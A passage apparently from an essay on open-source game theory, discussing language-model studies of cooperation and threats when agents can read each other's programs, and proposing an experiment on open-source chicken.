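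These agents could see each other's last program before writing their next one. Their programs could also respond to what had happened in earlier rounds, which probably explains why reading the code became less important. An author who submits one program for one match of chicken has neither advantage.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which avoids the exact proofs that FairBot needs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) uses language models to study cooperation under mutual transparency in a game where one player decides how to divide a sum of money. There still seems to be no experiment on open-source chicken itself. Such an experiment would be most useful for measuring how often models submit a program like DareBot, and how many of them stop when they expect the other program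 to resist, because the value of a measured threat depends on those two numbers and theory does not supply them.
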